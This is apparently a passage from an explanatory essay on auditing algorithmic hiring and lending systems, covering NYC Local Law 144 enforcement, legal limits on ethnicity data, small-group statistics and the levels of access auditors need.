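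Enforcement has been weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the law's first two years that called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff looked at 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city had found one. DCI Consulting, which carries out audits under the law, reports in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city has since promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

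This record is stronger evidence against Local Law 144 than against outcome testing. ProPublica and Obermeyer's team used real results and checked them against what later happened to people, which the law does not require auditors to do. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit every audit to a public archive and keep old ones available, because some employers or auditors replaced the first year's audit with the second year's at the same web address.

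### Data on ethnicity, and small groups

An auditor cannot compare groups without knowing who belongs to them. American lenders often lack this information, and job applicants can often decline to give it. In the EU, the GDPR forbids organisations to process data on ethnic origin unless an exception applies. It does not restrict data on sex or age in this way, so a lender there can test for bias against women more easily than against an ethnic minority.

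The EU's AI Act originally let developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data where strictly necessary to find and correct bias, with safeguards such as deleting the data afterwards. In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus on AI extended this permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them. The permission does not require a lender to look for bias, and a lender that fears what it might find has a reason not to.

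A lender that records ethnicity for testing could also use it to discriminate. An independent body could hold the data instead and give the lender only the results. But leaving ethnicity out of a model does not always protect minorities. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a university that relies on letters from teachers who underrate minority pupils. Only a model that uses pupils' ethnicity can detect that minority pupils do better than their letters suggest, and correct for it. It is uncertain whether the law would allow this.

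Outcome tests can be unreliable for small groups even when the data are complete. If a bank approves 60% of majority applicants and 4 of 10 applicants from a small minority, the ratio of approval rates is 0.67. One more minority approval would raise it to 0.83. Local Law 144 therefore lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, which often excludes Native Hawaiians and American Indians. This avoids misleading figures, but an audit may never protect the smallest groups. Combining data from several years or employers would give larger samples, but combining employers would hide which one caused a gap.

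An auditor with access to the model can also change only the name or postcode on a single application and see whether the result changes. This test works even when a group has only one member.

### What auditors need to see

An auditor has black-box access when she can submit inputs to a system and observe its outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every auditor should have at least this access. It works for any type of model, and repeated queries show how the system behaves. For a formula as small as the one Ana's lender uses, it is almost as good as having the formula. If the auditor can see scores, she needs only a few queries to discover that each postcode band adds 10 points.

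Larger models are harder to test in this way. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a model can take so many inputs that an auditor can try only a tiny fraction of them, and so may miss rare failures. A model may pass a simple statistical test for discrimination while its reasoning remains biased. A developer who knows the test can also adjust the model to pass it. Volkswagen did something similar when it designed engine software to cheat emissions tests.

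Black-box tests are also poor at finding causes. Kroll and colleagues describe a study in which researchers found that changing the gender in a user's advertising settings affected whether the user saw advertisements for high-paying jobs. The researchers could not find out how.

Casper and colleagues want auditors to have two further kinds of access. "White-box" access lets an auditor examine the model's internal workings. Finding no trace of an applicant's ethnicity inside a model, for example, would be better evidence than any number of matched applications, although the methods for such searches are still imperfect. "Outside-the-box" access covers the training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

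Much of their argument concerns large general-purpose models, which auditors search for hidden dangerous abilities. For a credit model with a fixed list of inputs, outside-the-box access probably matters more than white-box access. Obermeyer and his colleagues needed to know what the program predicted, which documents would have revealed. The investigators of the British medical school needed to see that its admissions program deducted points for having a non-European name, which either the code or a few matched applications would have shown.

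Companies object that auditors might leak their models. Casper and colleagues answer that a developer can let auditors test a model remotely without letting them copy it, or have them work on the developer's premises, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors do at nuclear sites. Financial auditors already sign confidentiality agreements and follow rules on conflicts of interest. Under such arrangements, trade secrecy would justify keeping a formula from Ana's neighbours but not from an inspector. Similarly, European courts now examine disputed secrets themselves.

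Confidential access makes the public more dependent on the auditor's honesty. Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor that passed hiring tools even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and they found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. Casper and colleagues want auditors to disclose what access they had and which methods they used. That would at least let job candidates tell whether a ratio of 0.95 came from real applicants or from randomly generated data.
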